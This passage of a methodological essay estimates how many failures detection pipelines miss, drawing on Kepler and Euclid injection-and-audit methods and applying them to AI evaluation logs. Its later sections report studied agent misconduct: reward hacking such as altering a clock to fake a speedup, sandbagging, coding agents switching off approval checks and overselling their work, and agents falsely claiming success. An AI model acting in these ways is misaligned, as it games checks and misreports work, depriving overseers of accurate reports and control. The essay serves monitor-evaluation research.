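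Restricting the analysis to events above a size cutoff can still give wrong estimates, because the cutoff may be in the wrong place. In Prabowo and Petrillo's simulations, raising it from magnitude 1.0 to 2.0 removed less than a quarter of the error in the slope and more than doubled the random variation in the estimates. Errors in measuring size also inflate the count above a cutoff. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that random errors move more earthquakes above the cutoff than below it. With a slope of 1 and typical errors of 0.2 magnitudes, the count above any cutoff would be about 11% too high.

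A complete sample of large cases also can't represent the whole population. Sonnenfeld and colleagues simulated a search that found every lens above each cutoff, and raising the cutoff still made the lenses in the sample less like galaxies in general.

Estimating the total requires correction, because small cases usually make up most of it. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 failures are mild, so an evaluator who ignored them could say almost nothing about overall recall. Correction is most justified where the detection probability D is moderate and someone has measured it directly. If D is 20%, each failure found represents five, and the evaluator can check the estimate with a modest audit. At 0.1%, the estimate depends almost entirely on luck or on the assumed shape of the distribution. A sensible compromise is to correct down to the smallest size at which the pipeline still finds a reasonable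 share of cases, and to report the number below that size as unknown.

Sometimes neither remedy is necessary, but showing this requires an estimate of the bias. Sonnenfeld and colleagues estimated the selection bias and found it small compared with current uncertainty about galaxy masses. They concluded that astronomers can use lenses to study the inner structure of galaxies without correcting for selection.

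## Planted cases as a test of what a pipeline detects

To correct a catalogue by weighting each find by 1/D, an evaluator needs to know D, the probability of detection. The evaluator can measure D by inserting known failures, called planted cases, and counting how many the pipeline finds. Astronomers call this injection and recovery. An evaluator can plant hundreds of failures, while an audit of 600 transcripts may turn up only two. But planted failures may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

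### Injection and recovery step by step

1. Choose the features that probably affect detection, such as how obvious a failure is, and create known failures across the whole range, including some that the pipeline will almost certainly miss.
2. Insert them into the log with no mark that a classifier or reviewer could notice.
3. Run every stage as usual, from the first filter to the final human decision.
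4. Record which planted cases come out as confirmed failures, using a matching rule fixed in advance.
5. Fit a recovery curve, which is an estimate of the selection function D.
6. Weight each real find by 1/D.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example plants 200 failures of three grades and also grades the 300 real finds.

| Grade | Planted | Recovered | Detection probability | Real finds | Estimated real failures |
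|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 45 | 90% | 180 | 200 |
| Moderate | 50 | 25 | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | | 300 | 600 |

Estimated recall is 300/600, or 50%. The pipeline recovered only 40% of the planted cases, but that figure reflects the mix the evaluator chose to plant. Extra subtle cases are worth planting because low detection probabilities are hard to measure. Even with 100 subtle cases planted and 10 recovered, the exact 95% interval for the detection probability is 4.9% to 17.6%. The 20 subtle failures the pipeline found could therefore be out of a total of 114 to 408, and that uncertainty alone puts recall between 37% and 58%.

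Planting can also disturb the pipeline. If reviewers read the 1,000 transcripts with the highest scores, every planted case among them takes the place of a real one. The evaluator should keep the score cutoff from before planting and have reviewers read the extra transcripts.

### The Kepler planet search

NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored nearly 200,000 stars for about four years. Its software searched for transits, the regular dips in a star's brightness as a planet passes in front of it. A detection required at least three transits and a combined signal at least 7.1 times the noise. A second program, the Robovetter, then selected the planet candidates from these detections. The final catalogue, described in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017), lists 4,034 candidates.

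Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) measured how many planets the Kepler pipeline missed by adding one simulated planet to the pixel data of each of 146,295 stars (*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*). The orbital periods mostly ranged from half a day to 500 days, and the researchers chose the planets' sizes to give signal strengths from 0 to 20. The pipeline recovered 45,281 of the simulated planets, or 31%. The figure is low because they planted many signals below the detection threshold to see how detection declines as signals weaken.

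They fitted the results with this curve for a signal of strength x:

D(x) = c × F(x; a, b)

F is the cumulative gamma distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its shape a and scale b set where and how steeply it rises, and c is the plateau for strong signals. For stars with well-behaved noise and planets with periods under 350 days, a is 33.54, b is 0.2478 and c is 97.31%. The next table compares this curve with an ideal detector limited only by random noise.

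| Signal strength | Recovery, fitted curve | Recovery, ideal detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 14% |
| 7.1 (threshold) | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 42% | 82% |
| 10 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 96% | 100% |
| 15 | 97% | 100% |

An ideal detector finds half the signals at the threshold because noise is equally likely to push them above or below it. The real search found only a fifth of them. Its detection rate also depended on more than signal strength. As signals got stronger, the rate levelled off at about 90% for stars with more troublesome noise, and this plateau fell from 95–96% to 87–91% at the longest periods.

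An earlier experiment shows how much the curve affects the final estimate. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2015) took 352 planet candidates between one and two times the Earth's radius and used three different curves to estimate how common such planets are. The pessimistic curve rises linearly from 0% at a strength of 6 to 100% at 16. Other researchers had inferred it from an earlier catalogue without planting any cases.

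| Orbital period | Planets per 100 stars, ideal detector | Measured curve | Pessimistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 days | 5.26 | 6.38 | 8.81 |
| 20–40 days | 5.15 | 6.43 | 9.25 |
| 80–160 days | 9.62 | 13.11 | 22.42 |

Every column uses the same candidates. For periods of 20 to 40 days, the pessimistic curve gives a rate 44% above the measured one, and assuming an ideal detector gives a rate 20% below it. The calculation ignores false positives among the candidates, so these are not serious estimates of how common planets are, but they show how much an untested guess about recall can change the estimated rate.

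Planted cases can also show why a pipeline misses cases. In the 2015 experiment, the search missed 397 planted planets with signals stronger than 15, which it should have found easily. About three quarters of them had orbits shorter than three days. A filter meant to remove regular variations in a star's own brightness had removed the planets' signals too.

A recovery curve applies only to the version of the pipeline that produced it. A bug in the final Kepler search created 1,498 extra detections, but it was absent during some of the injection tests. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* therefore leaves those detections out, even though some might have been interesting. Similarly, an evaluator who changes an AI judge's model or prompt needs to run the planted cases again.

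### Multiplying recall across stages

Planted cases test only the stages they pass through. *Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (2021), a study of Kepler's second mission, added simulated planets before the software cleaned up the brightness measurements, because adding them afterwards would have hidden any losses from the cleaning. The seeded positives described earlier enter after the classifier, so they test the reviewers but not the classifier.

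Planted cases also have to go through every stage of the pipeline, including the final review. In the early Kepler catalogues, people decided which detections were planets, and the injection tests did not cover their decisions. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from this process the most important step towards measuring its recall, because the Robovetter, the software that replaced them, can classify thousands of planted signals exactly as it classifies real ones. AI evaluators who want to keep human review will have to use fewer planted cases.

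The recall of a whole pipeline is

recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 among the cases that passed stage 1 × ...

This is always correct when every factor refers to the same population. The error comes from measuring each stage separately on all cases and multiplying the averages. With D₁ and D₂ for the two stages' detection probabilities, and assuming that the stages err independently on cases with the same features,

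true recall = average D₁ × average D₂ + Cov(D₁, D₂)

The covariance is positive when the same features make a failure hard to find at both stages. Suppose half of all failures are obvious and half are subtle.

| | Classifier flags | Reviewers recognise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Subtle | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 49.5% |

Multiplying the classifier's average of 60% by the reviewers' average of 70% gives 42%, which is too low because the reviewers' average includes many subtle failures that the classifier would never have sent them. Reviewers recognise 82.5% of the failures that do reach them, so the pipeline detects 60% of 82.5%, or 49.5%. If reviewers were instead best at recognising the kinds of failure that the classifier tends to miss, multiplying the averages would give too high a figure.

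Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, largely avoid this error. They measure the Robovetter only on planted planets that the search had recovered, and multiply the two probabilities separately for each combination of period and signal strength. The product is then wrong only if some other feature affects both stages. Leaving out the Robovetter's losses would have lowered their estimate from 0.43 to 0.39 planets per star, for planets of 0.75 to 2.5 Earth radii with periods of 50 to 400 days.

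False alarms mattered more for the planets most like the Earth. To create known false alarms, the Kepler team flipped the brightness measurements upside down, which turns every real dip into a bump, and also shuffled them in time, so any planet candidate in the altered data had to be a mistake. When Bryson and colleagues corrected for false alarms and for other objects that imitate planets, their estimate for planets within 20% of the Earth's size and orbital period fell from 0.034 to 0.015 per star. Even that figure depends on extrapolating from larger planets with shorter orbits. *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars* (2020) notes that recall is especially low near Kepler's detection limit, where the potentially habitable planets are.

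### The first Euclid lens search

Euclid is a European space telescope whose first search for gravitational lenses covered a small batch of data known as Q1. Neural networks ranked about a million galaxies, volunteers looked at the 78,214 with the highest scores and 40,000 chosen at random, and experts graded 7,362 candidates. In *Mass-to-light ratio of elliptical galaxies* (November 2026), Sonnenfeld, Nersesian and colleagues reconstructed the search's recall for "golden" lenses, the ones that are clearest and easiest to measure.

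| Stage | Evidence | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Flagged 5 of 6 real lenses in the random sample | 83% |
| Volunteers | Accepted 1,826 of 1,861 simulated lenses | 98% |
| Experts | Accepted 114 of 146 simulated lenses | 78% |
| All stages | Product | 64% |

The two human stages together have a recall of 77%. Most of the loss occurs at the expert stage, because the experts also had to keep false lenses out of the catalogue.

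The 83% is the least certain number because it is based on only five out of six, which has an exact confidence interval of 36% to 99.6%. That uncertainty alone means overall recall could be anywhere from 27% to 76%. The 77% is based on a larger sample, but it depends on the simulated lenses being as hard to recognise as real ones, which Sonnenfeld and colleagues could not check.

Multiplying the two recalls to get 64% adds another problem, because the simulated lenses shown to people did not first have to pass the networks. If the networks and the people miss entirely different lenses, the networks' recall of 83% and the people's recall of 77% combine to 60%. If people would have rejected every lens that the networks missed, the combined recall is 77%. Faint or small arcs are probably difficult for both, so the true figure may well be above 64%.

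However, neither factor includes the lenses that the search lost before the networks ran. The search had removed every object that matched an entry in a star catalogue, including 11 of the 95 golden lenses now known. Another search found those 11, so Sonnenfeld and colleagues regard 64% as a lower limit for their combined sample, but it could be too high for the main search alone.

### Planted cases that are easier or stranger than real ones

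Recovery measures recall on planted failures. It equals recall on real failures only if planted and real failures with the same recorded features are equally easy to find.

Kepler researchers can defend this assumption fairly well, because the physics of a transit is simple and they add the simulated dip to measurements of a real star, so the noise is real. Simulated and real transits still differ slightly. Bryson and colleagues note that real planets can have lopsided dips or off-schedule transits, either of which might lead the Robovetter to reject them.

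AI evaluators have no comparable theory of what a failure looks like. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors on injected failures, then ran 30 episodes without injecting any. Eleven failures arose naturally, and in seven the agent stopped without finishing the task. The monitors read a record of the agent's steps, which leaves out any step the agent never took. Their recall on injected failures was therefore a poor predictor of their recall on most of the natural ones. A five-line check for completion caught all seven unfinished tasks.

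In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues describe a GPT-5 system that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, and inserted six mistakes into every copy. The system found an average of 60% of the 90 mistakes over three runs.

| Type of mistake | Recall |
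|---|---|
| Mathematics or formulas | 66.7% |
| Tables or figures | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-references | 53.8% |

With so few mistakes of each type, differences of this size could be due to chance. They also hardly affect overall recall, which is 62% if we weight each type by how often the checker flagged it in 2,500 published papers.

On those papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes each. In a sample of 60 papers, people confirmed 83.2% of the flags they examined. If that rate and the 60% detection rate held across all the papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). Bianchi and colleagues more cautiously treat their count as a conservative estimate.

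The real average could be even higher. Mistakes in published papers got past their authors and peer reviewers, so they may be subtler than inserted ones. An inserted mistake may also contradict the unchanged text around it, which gives the checker a clue. However, most of the published mistakes were minor, and reviewers may have missed them because they didn't care about them, rather than because the mistakes were hard to see.

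In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts for testing monitors. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR summarises these results as catching 80% to 90% of the known bad runs.

The reward hacking was unprompted, so these examples are realistic. But METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and using models to classify transcripts. People then reviewed every example. A hack with an ordinary score and none of the keywords had little chance of entering the dataset. The test is also partly circular, because language models helped choose the examples that METR then used to test language models.

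This selection effect may be large. The dataset includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes harmless but did not review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 mislabeled transcripts, compared with the 171 unprompted examples of all kinds that METR confirmed. Many of the 490 may be mild, such as an agent giving up early. But if the searches missed as many reward hacks as they found, and the monitor caught only 30% of the missed ones, the monitor's true recall would be 59% instead of 87%.

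The sandbagging examples have the opposite weakness, since METR created them by instructing a model to underperform and warns that the results are often obvious. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging to compare them with.

A monitor may miss behavior that people find obvious. In one real transcript, an agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock so that the program's running time appeared 1,000 times shorter. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of zero. Evaluators who grade planted cases only by how obvious they look to a person could therefore misjudge which ones the classifier will find.

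How many failures the monitor catches also depends on the cutoff. In the running example, a false positive rate of 5% would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms, but reviewers can read only 1,000 transcripts. They would need a stricter cutoff, and the monitor would then catch fewer failures.

### Better planted cases, and how to combine them with audits

Altering real transcripts is usually safer than inventing new ones. An evaluator could take a confirmed failure, remove the sentence that gave it away, and then make further versions, each harder to spot. The rest of the transcript stays real, just as the background data does when astronomers add a simulated planet's signal to observations of a real star. But because the pipeline found the original failures, this method produces harder versions of familiar failures and no unfamiliar kinds.

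Editing a planted transcript can leave traces that mark it as planted. METR used a model to remove passages in which the sandbagging agents mentioned their instructions, and ran all the reasoning in the dataset through the same procedure so that the editing would not distinguish prompted transcripts from the rest.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes researchers who had too few natural violations to develop their scanners, so they modified real tasks and prompts to produce more. They used none of these synthetic violations in the final performance figures. As with audits, cases used to improve a classifier cannot also be used to certify it.

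The planted cases should also vary in difficulty, from obvious failures to ones the pipeline almost never finds. If the evaluator in the running example had planted only obvious failures, the pipeline would have recovered 90% of them, and the 300 real failures it found would have implied that it missed only 33.

To test realism, evaluators can ask people or models to tell planted cases from natural ones. *OSynth* (2026) did this with synthetic meeting transcripts. Shown 50 real and 50 synthetic transcripts, GPT-5.4 was right 59% of the time, but it labeled 91 of the 100 as real, so its mistakes are only weak evidence that the synthetic ones were convincing. The reasons given by people who correctly identified synthetic excerpts were more useful, because they named flaws a designer could fix: overly explicit agendas, clean changes of topic and almost no overlapping speech.

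A planted case can look realistic and still be too easy to detect, so it's worth comparing classifier scores as well. If planted failures of moderate difficulty score much higher than known real failures of the same difficulty, the planted ones are probably too easy. This comparison mostly covers scores above the cutoff, because the only known real failures below it are the few that an audit has found.

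An audit can correct the curve even when the planted cases are too easy. For each grade, the estimated number missed is

finds × (1 − D) / D

In the running example, the planted cases imply 300 missed failures, of which 20 are obvious, 100 are moderate and 180 are subtle. If we again assume that reviewers make no mistakes, all 300 are in the remainder, and an audit of 600 transcripts should find about two. Finding two would support the curve. If the audit found six, the estimate would be 990 missed failures, and a result that high would happen only about 1% of the time if the curve were right.

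The evaluator could then keep the shape of the curve and take its level from the audit. If the planted cases were too easy, and this raised the odds of detection, D / (1 − D), by the same factor in every grade, then the estimated number missed in each grade rises by that factor, which here is 990/300, or 3.3.

| Grade | Real finds | Missed, planted cases alone | Missed, scaled to the audit | Corrected detection probability |
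|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 180 | 20 | 66 | 73% |
| Moderate | 100 | 100 | 330 | 23% |
| Subtle | 20 | 180 | 594 | 3% |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 990 | |

Six audit finds are too few to show how the missed failures divide between grades, and the planted cases cannot reliably show how many there are. The estimate therefore takes the total from the audit and the split between grades from the planted cases. The total remains as uncertain as the audit. The split depends on the assumption of a common factor, which would fail if, for example, only the subtle planted cases were unrealistic, or if the log contained a kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant. The audit could still find failures of that kind, but the curve would assign them to the wrong grades.

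## The Euclid search for gravitational lenses

In November 2026, astronomers published a search of 2,000 square degrees of sky with the Euclid telescope, about 30 times the area of the first Euclid lens search. They used a random audit, simulated lenses and lenses reported by earlier surveys to check what the pipeline had missed. The three checks gave very different figures.

In a gravitational lens, a massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into several images, an arc, or a complete ring. According to ESA's *Euclid lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map of the Universe*, only one galaxy in several thousand acts as a lens.

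### From 68 million objects to 15,000 lenses

*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) presents the catalogue, and *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline. Euclid detected about 900 million objects in this area. A simple filter removed stars and very faint galaxies, leaving 68 million. The first search had also discarded anything that matched a star catalogue, but the team dropped that rule for this search because it had removed some relatively nearby lenses.

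Five neural networks, built by different teams, scored all 68 million objects. A trial on 50 square degrees had shown how the share of lenses fell as one moved down each network's ranking. The Euclid team used these results to set a separate cutoff for each network, at the rank where the expected share of sure or probable lenses fell to 8%. About 220,000 of the most promising objects went to volunteers.

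Nearly 7,000 volunteers first judged whether each image showed a lens, then graded the more promising ones. In the last stage, 67 experts graded about 30,000 candidates, with an average of ten experts per candidate. Objects with the highest scores from the networks or the first volunteer stage went directly to the experts, so that a volunteer's mistake could not remove an obvious lens.

| Expert grade | Meaning | Objects |
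|---|---|---|
| Sure | Clear signs of lensing | 6,073 |
| Probable | Signs of lensing that need more evidence | 8,999 |
| Possible | Features that could have another cause | 9,010 |
| Not a lens | | 2,580 |

If we count sure and probable lenses as successes, the precision of the experts' pool was 57%.

### The audit built into the search

The volunteers also saw 50,000 objects drawn at random from the 68 million, regardless of their network scores. These included five sure lenses and 16 probable ones. Scaling up the five gives an estimate of 6,800 sure lenses in the whole search area, but the exact 95% interval is wide, from about 2,200 to 15,900.

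The team already knew how many lenses the search had found, so it got a more precise answer by estimating only how many each stage had missed. It used the 50,000 random objects to estimate how many the networks missed. For the volunteers, experts graded random samples of about 1,000 objects from the first volunteer stage and 2,000 from the second, regardless of the volunteers' scores.

The experts could not grade the 50,000, because that would have taken more work than the rest of their grading combined. A lens the networks had rejected therefore counted only if the volunteers noticed it. To allow for this, Holloway and colleagues divided the estimated network losses by the volunteers' recall, which was 50% for lenses graded sure and 24% for lenses graded either sure or probable. These rates are low partly because they exclude the obvious lenses the networks had sent directly to the experts.

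The next table covers the main search, which left out 250 square degrees used for trials. A stage "found" a lens if that stage sent the lens directly to the experts and they confirmed it. The ranges are roughly 95% intervals.

| Stage | Objects rejected | Sure: found | Sure: lost | Sure or probable: found | Sure or probable: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 60 million | 4,000 | 490 (0–5,790) | 6,300 | 5,300 (400–21,700) |
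| Volunteers, first stage | 105,000 | 470 | 270 (30–1,770) | 1,600 | 7,100 (3,900–11,700) |
| Volunteers, second stage | 22,000 | 510 | 860 (630–1,190) | 2,700 | 7,000 (6,350–7,780) |

The search found 4,980 sure lenses and missed about 1,620, which suggests a recall of 75%. The published recall for the main search is 73%, which is lower because the number of lenses the networks missed could be far above the central estimate but not far below it. The published recall for sure and probable lenses together is 34%.

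Recall was higher over the full 2,000 square degrees because the trial searches had no second volunteer stage and found more sure lenses per square degree. The main search implies about 7,500 sure lenses in the full area. The catalogue has 6,073 of them, a recall of 81% (+9, −17). For sure and probable lenses together, recall is 43% (+7, −8).

These two figures imply that the search found only about a third of the probable lenses, and that the catalogue over-represents obvious cases. Sure lenses make up 40% of the sure and probable lenses in the catalogue, but only about 21% of the estimated total in the sky.

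### A zero count and its very wide interval

The networks had rejected 49,876 of the random objects, and none turned out to be a sure lens. Holloway and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a lens to the count. The median of the resulting distribution is about one sure lens per 220,000 rejected objects, or roughly 270 among 60 million. Dividing by the volunteers' recall of 50% gives about 550, close to the published 490.

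This estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, as Lines and colleagues acknowledge. A uniform prior would have given a median of about 1,700 and lowered the estimated recall in the main search to about 64%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3,600 sure lenses before the correction for the volunteers' recall and 7,200 after it. If the networks had missed that many, recall would be 37%.

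The published error bars look narrower because they cover only the middle 68% of the distribution. Under the team's model, there is about a one-in-six chance that recall for sure lenses is below 64%. A larger sample would help, but to bring the upper limit on the networks' losses down to 500 sure lenses, volunteers would have to look at about 720,000 random objects without finding one. They looked at about 300,000 images of all kinds in this search.

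The estimate of how many sure and probable lenses the networks missed depends on a single probable lens. It represents about 1,200 lenses among the rejected objects, or 5,000 after correcting for the volunteers' recall. That correction assumes that volunteers spot lenses the networks rejected as reliably as they spot lenses the networks passed. If the rejected lenses are also harder for people to spot, the true losses are larger.

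The team also meant the sample to guard against circular training. They had retrained the networks on lenses that earlier versions had helped to find, which could have strengthened the networks' bias toward familiar types. One rejected lens is far too few to show whether that happened.

### Expert time as the main limit

The losses at the second volunteer stage are much better measured, and they were large because the experts had no time to look at more candidates. An object normally went to the experts only if the volunteers' grades implied at least an 87% chance that it was a sure or probable lens. Experts also graded a random sample of 781 of the higher-scoring objects that missed this cutoff. Of these, 369 (47%) were sure or probable lenses, not far below the 57% among objects that met the cutoff.

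Better classifiers alone could not have raised recall above 76%, even if every object the experts graded had been a sure or probable lens. A recall of 43% implies about 35,000 such lenses in the search area, but the experts graded only 26,662 different objects.

The experts had already given roughly 4,000 grades each. The finished survey will cover seven times as much sky, and Lines and colleagues think later searches will probably have to automate the final grading. Experts' time would then no longer limit the search, but the audit would need another way to establish which images show lenses, or a sample that experts still graded by hand.

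### Simulated lenses and the missing test of the networks

The audit treats the experts' grades as correct, so it cannot count lenses that the experts would fail to recognise. The team measured those losses by inserting simulated lenses at the first volunteer stage. A simulated lens counted as recovered only if it passed both volunteer stages and the experts then graded it "sure" or "probable".

The share of simulated lenses that people recovered depended mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly the distant galaxy's light stands out from the background. When the ratio was below about 10, they typically recovered fewer than 20%. At a given ratio, they recovered more of the lenses with large rings, but a large ring did not make up for a very weak signal.

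The results apply only to real lenses that resemble the simulated ones. The simulations did not represent spiral galaxies, mergers or groups of galaxies well, and people probably miss more lenses of those kinds. The volunteers had also practised on simulated lenses with feedback, which may have made them better at recognising simulations than real lenses. But in the main search, the networks could also send candidates directly to the experts, and this route supplied 80% of the sure lenses found. Simulated lenses could not be sent this way, so the real search probably recovered a larger share of bright, obvious lenses than this test did.

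Putting simulated lenses through the networks as well would give a misleading estimate of how many real lenses they miss. In *From simulations to sky*, Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on simulations and tested it on simulated and real lenses. It recovered up to 92% of the simulated lenses with no false alarms, but only 50% of the real ones, and just 24% of the real objects it flagged were lenses. The simulations look realistic to people, but a network can learn to recognise subtle traces of how they were made, such as noise patterns.

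The networks in the 2026 search were also trained on real lenses, which improves performance on real images. But most of their training sets included simulations too, so a high recovery rate for similar simulations could be due to their resemblance to the training data. Nobody has yet measured the networks' selection function for real lenses.

*Learning machine learning* (Vincken, Lines and colleagues, 2026) compared the networks and found that they ranked candidates very differently. Some ranked lenses with large Einstein radii higher, while others ranked compact ones higher, so combining the networks should make the catalogue more varied. However, the comparison uses lenses that the search had found, so it cannot reveal a type that all five networks reject.

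### Lenses that other surveys had already found

Earlier surveys had reported many lens candidates in the same area of sky, but Euclid's sharper images showed that some were not lenses. Astronomers inspected the old candidates again and kept 549, classing 303 as sure and 246 as possible. The next table shows what happened to them in the search.

| | Sure | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 290 (96%) | 138 (56%) |
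| Missing from the catalogue or removed by the first filter | 1 | 7 |
| Rejected by the networks | 4 | 40 |
| Rejected by the volunteers | 8 | 58 |
| Conflicting grades | 0 | 3 |

This is the only one of the three checks that covers every stage, including the first filter, which neither the audit nor the simulations could test. Only eight of the 549 lenses never reached the networks, so that filter did very little harm. In six of those eight cases, a fault in the image had prevented Euclid's software from detecting the object.

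The test also gives the best direct evidence about the networks. They rejected four of the 302 sure lenses that reached them, two because of image-processing problems and two because the lenses did not fit inside the image. They rejected 40 of the 239 possible lenses, a rate about 13 times as high.

The exact 95% interval for the recovery of sure lenses is 93% to 98%, far narrower than the audit's. But the lenses tested don't represent the whole population. Most of the earlier surveys used ground-based telescopes, for which the atmosphere blurs small rings, so they found mainly bright lenses with large Einstein radii. These are also the easiest lenses for Euclid's pipeline to find. Lines and colleagues therefore treat 96% as an upper limit on recall for all lenses. Testing more lenses from the same surveys would narrow the interval without making the sample more representative.

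### Disagreement among the experts

Expert judgment affects all three checks, and the experts often disagreed. When Holloway and colleagues compared 19 experts on a shared set of images, some were much more willing than others to call an object a sure lens. The team compared each expert's grades with the average of everyone else's and adjusted for how strict or generous that expert was. This adjustment makes the grades more consistent, but it cannot detect an error that most of the experts share.

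*Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement is greatest for the middle grades, among both volunteers and researchers, and recommends replacing grades with calibrated probabilities. That will require outside evidence, mainly spectra, which can show whether an arc and the galaxy it surrounds are at different distances. A survey starting in late 2026 should provide spectra for 10,000 lenses.

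Recall for sure lenses also depends on the minimum average expert score an object needs to count as sure. This was 2 out of 3 during the trial searches, and the team later raised it to 2.5 to make the grade more reliable. Going back to 2 would turn some probable lenses into sure ones. Since the pipeline misses most probable lenses, recall for sure lenses would probably fall, even though the search itself had not changed.

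### Why 81%, 20% and 96% can all be right

The three checks measure recall for different lenses and different parts of the pipeline.

| Check | Question | Result | Losses it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | What share would experts have found if they had graded all 68 million objects? | 81% of sure, 43% of sure and probable | Those in the first filter, and lenses that experts do not recognise |
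| Simulated lenses | How often do people recognise a lens of a given brightness and size? | Typically under 20% for weak signals | Those in the first filter and the networks |
| Known lenses | How often does the search find lenses that earlier surveys could see? | 96% of sure, 56% of possible | Those among lenses too small or faint for earlier surveys |

The 96% figure is correct, but quoting it alone would badly mislead anyone studying faint lenses. The 81% is the best single figure for obvious lenses, though it is less certain than its error bars suggest. Studies of the whole population should start from the 43%, which still excludes every lens too faint for an expert to recognise in Euclid's images.

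Averaging the figures would make no sense, but we can check them against each other. The audit is consistent with the networks having missed thousands of sure lenses, while the known lenses suggest that the networks rarely reject a bright, large one. If the networks did miss thousands, most of those lenses must be smaller or fainter than the ones earlier surveys could find.

Theoretical forecasts made before the search predicted about 23,000 discoverable lenses in this area. Lines and colleagues reject using this total for a fourth estimate of recall, which would be about 66% given the 15,072 sure and probable lenses, because the lenses they found differ from those in the forecast. They have larger Einstein radii than predicted, and the distant galaxies are more than twice as bright. The two populations overlap only partly, and many of the small, faint lenses in the forecast are probably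 still undiscovered.

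## Estimating missed failures in AI evaluation logs

The Euclid team could test its search on lenses that other surveys had already found. AI evaluators rarely have a similar list of known failures, because nobody outside their organisation has read the same transcripts. Their estimate of missed failures therefore depends mainly on how they check the transcripts their classifier did not flag.

### How evaluators check unflagged transcripts

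The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues is the closest thing to a standard procedure. AISI led the work, with contributors from CAISI, METR and other groups. The guide recommends sampling unflagged cases but does not specify how many, and it lists the right size for a validation set as an open question for the field.

In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in transcripts of hacking puzzles. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few but missed some clear refusals that contained none of the keywords. They replaced the search with a language model and checked it on 25% of their transcripts, a share they based on METR's work on MALT. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998.

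A fixed percentage is an odd way to choose the size of an audit. If people read a random quarter of the unflagged transcripts, each missed failure has a three-in-four chance of escaping the sample. If they find none, the 95% upper limit is ten missed failures, whatever the size of the log. In a log of 400 runs, they would read about 100 transcripts, and ten missed failures would be 2.5% of all runs. In the running example, they would have to read nearly 25,000 transcripts to show with the same confidence that recall is at least 97%, which few evaluators could justify.

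The guide also recommends drawing validation cases from every category and confidence level. This helps expose a scanner's weaknesses, but rare categories then make up a larger share of the validation set than of the log. A score such as F1 describes the scanner's performance on the log only if the evaluator weights the cases to match the log's proportions. After seeing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and claim the task is unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. Evaluators who copy this procedure need a fresh sample for their final score.

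In 2026, the research organisation Transluce used AI judges to look for misconduct in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of two kinds, each in about 2% of sessions. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakened a check on its own work without permission, for instance by switching off the rule that someone must approve new code. In "overselling", it told the user that its work was more complete or better tested than it was. A second model then tried to refute each case the first had marked as severe. This second review could remove false alarms but not add missed cases, so it could only lower the rates.

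That policy suits researchers who want every published example to hold up under scrutiny, but it means the 2% figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true rate. A modest audit of unflagged sessions would have helped. If people had read 300 of them at random and found no severe monitor evasion, the rule of three would have limited the missed cases to about 84. With roughly 160 cases found, recall would have been at least 66%.

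*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) includes an audit of this kind. The researchers used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People then read a random sample of 361 of the 34,987 posts the model had not flagged and found disclosures in six. That rate implies about 580 missed disclosures among all the unflagged posts, with an exact interval of roughly 210 to 1,250.

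The result, 1.7%, is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. The paper calls it a false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of disclosures that the model missed. If the model had correctly flagged 1,000 posts, that share would be 37%. The researchers also redrew the posts' labels and repeated their main regression to test whether classification errors could change its conclusion, and others should copy this step.

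Some benchmarks include a check of whether an agent completed the task, so researchers can measure recall without an audit. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses tau2-bench to study false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task that it failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the strongest AI judge caught 13% of the false successes, while random selection would have caught 10%. A small model based on word frequencies caught 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms.

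The small model learned from labelled runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. But its scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.41, and each method caught some failures that the other missed. A pair like this would probably give a better overlap estimate than two leading language models.

### A judge whose notes never reached the gate

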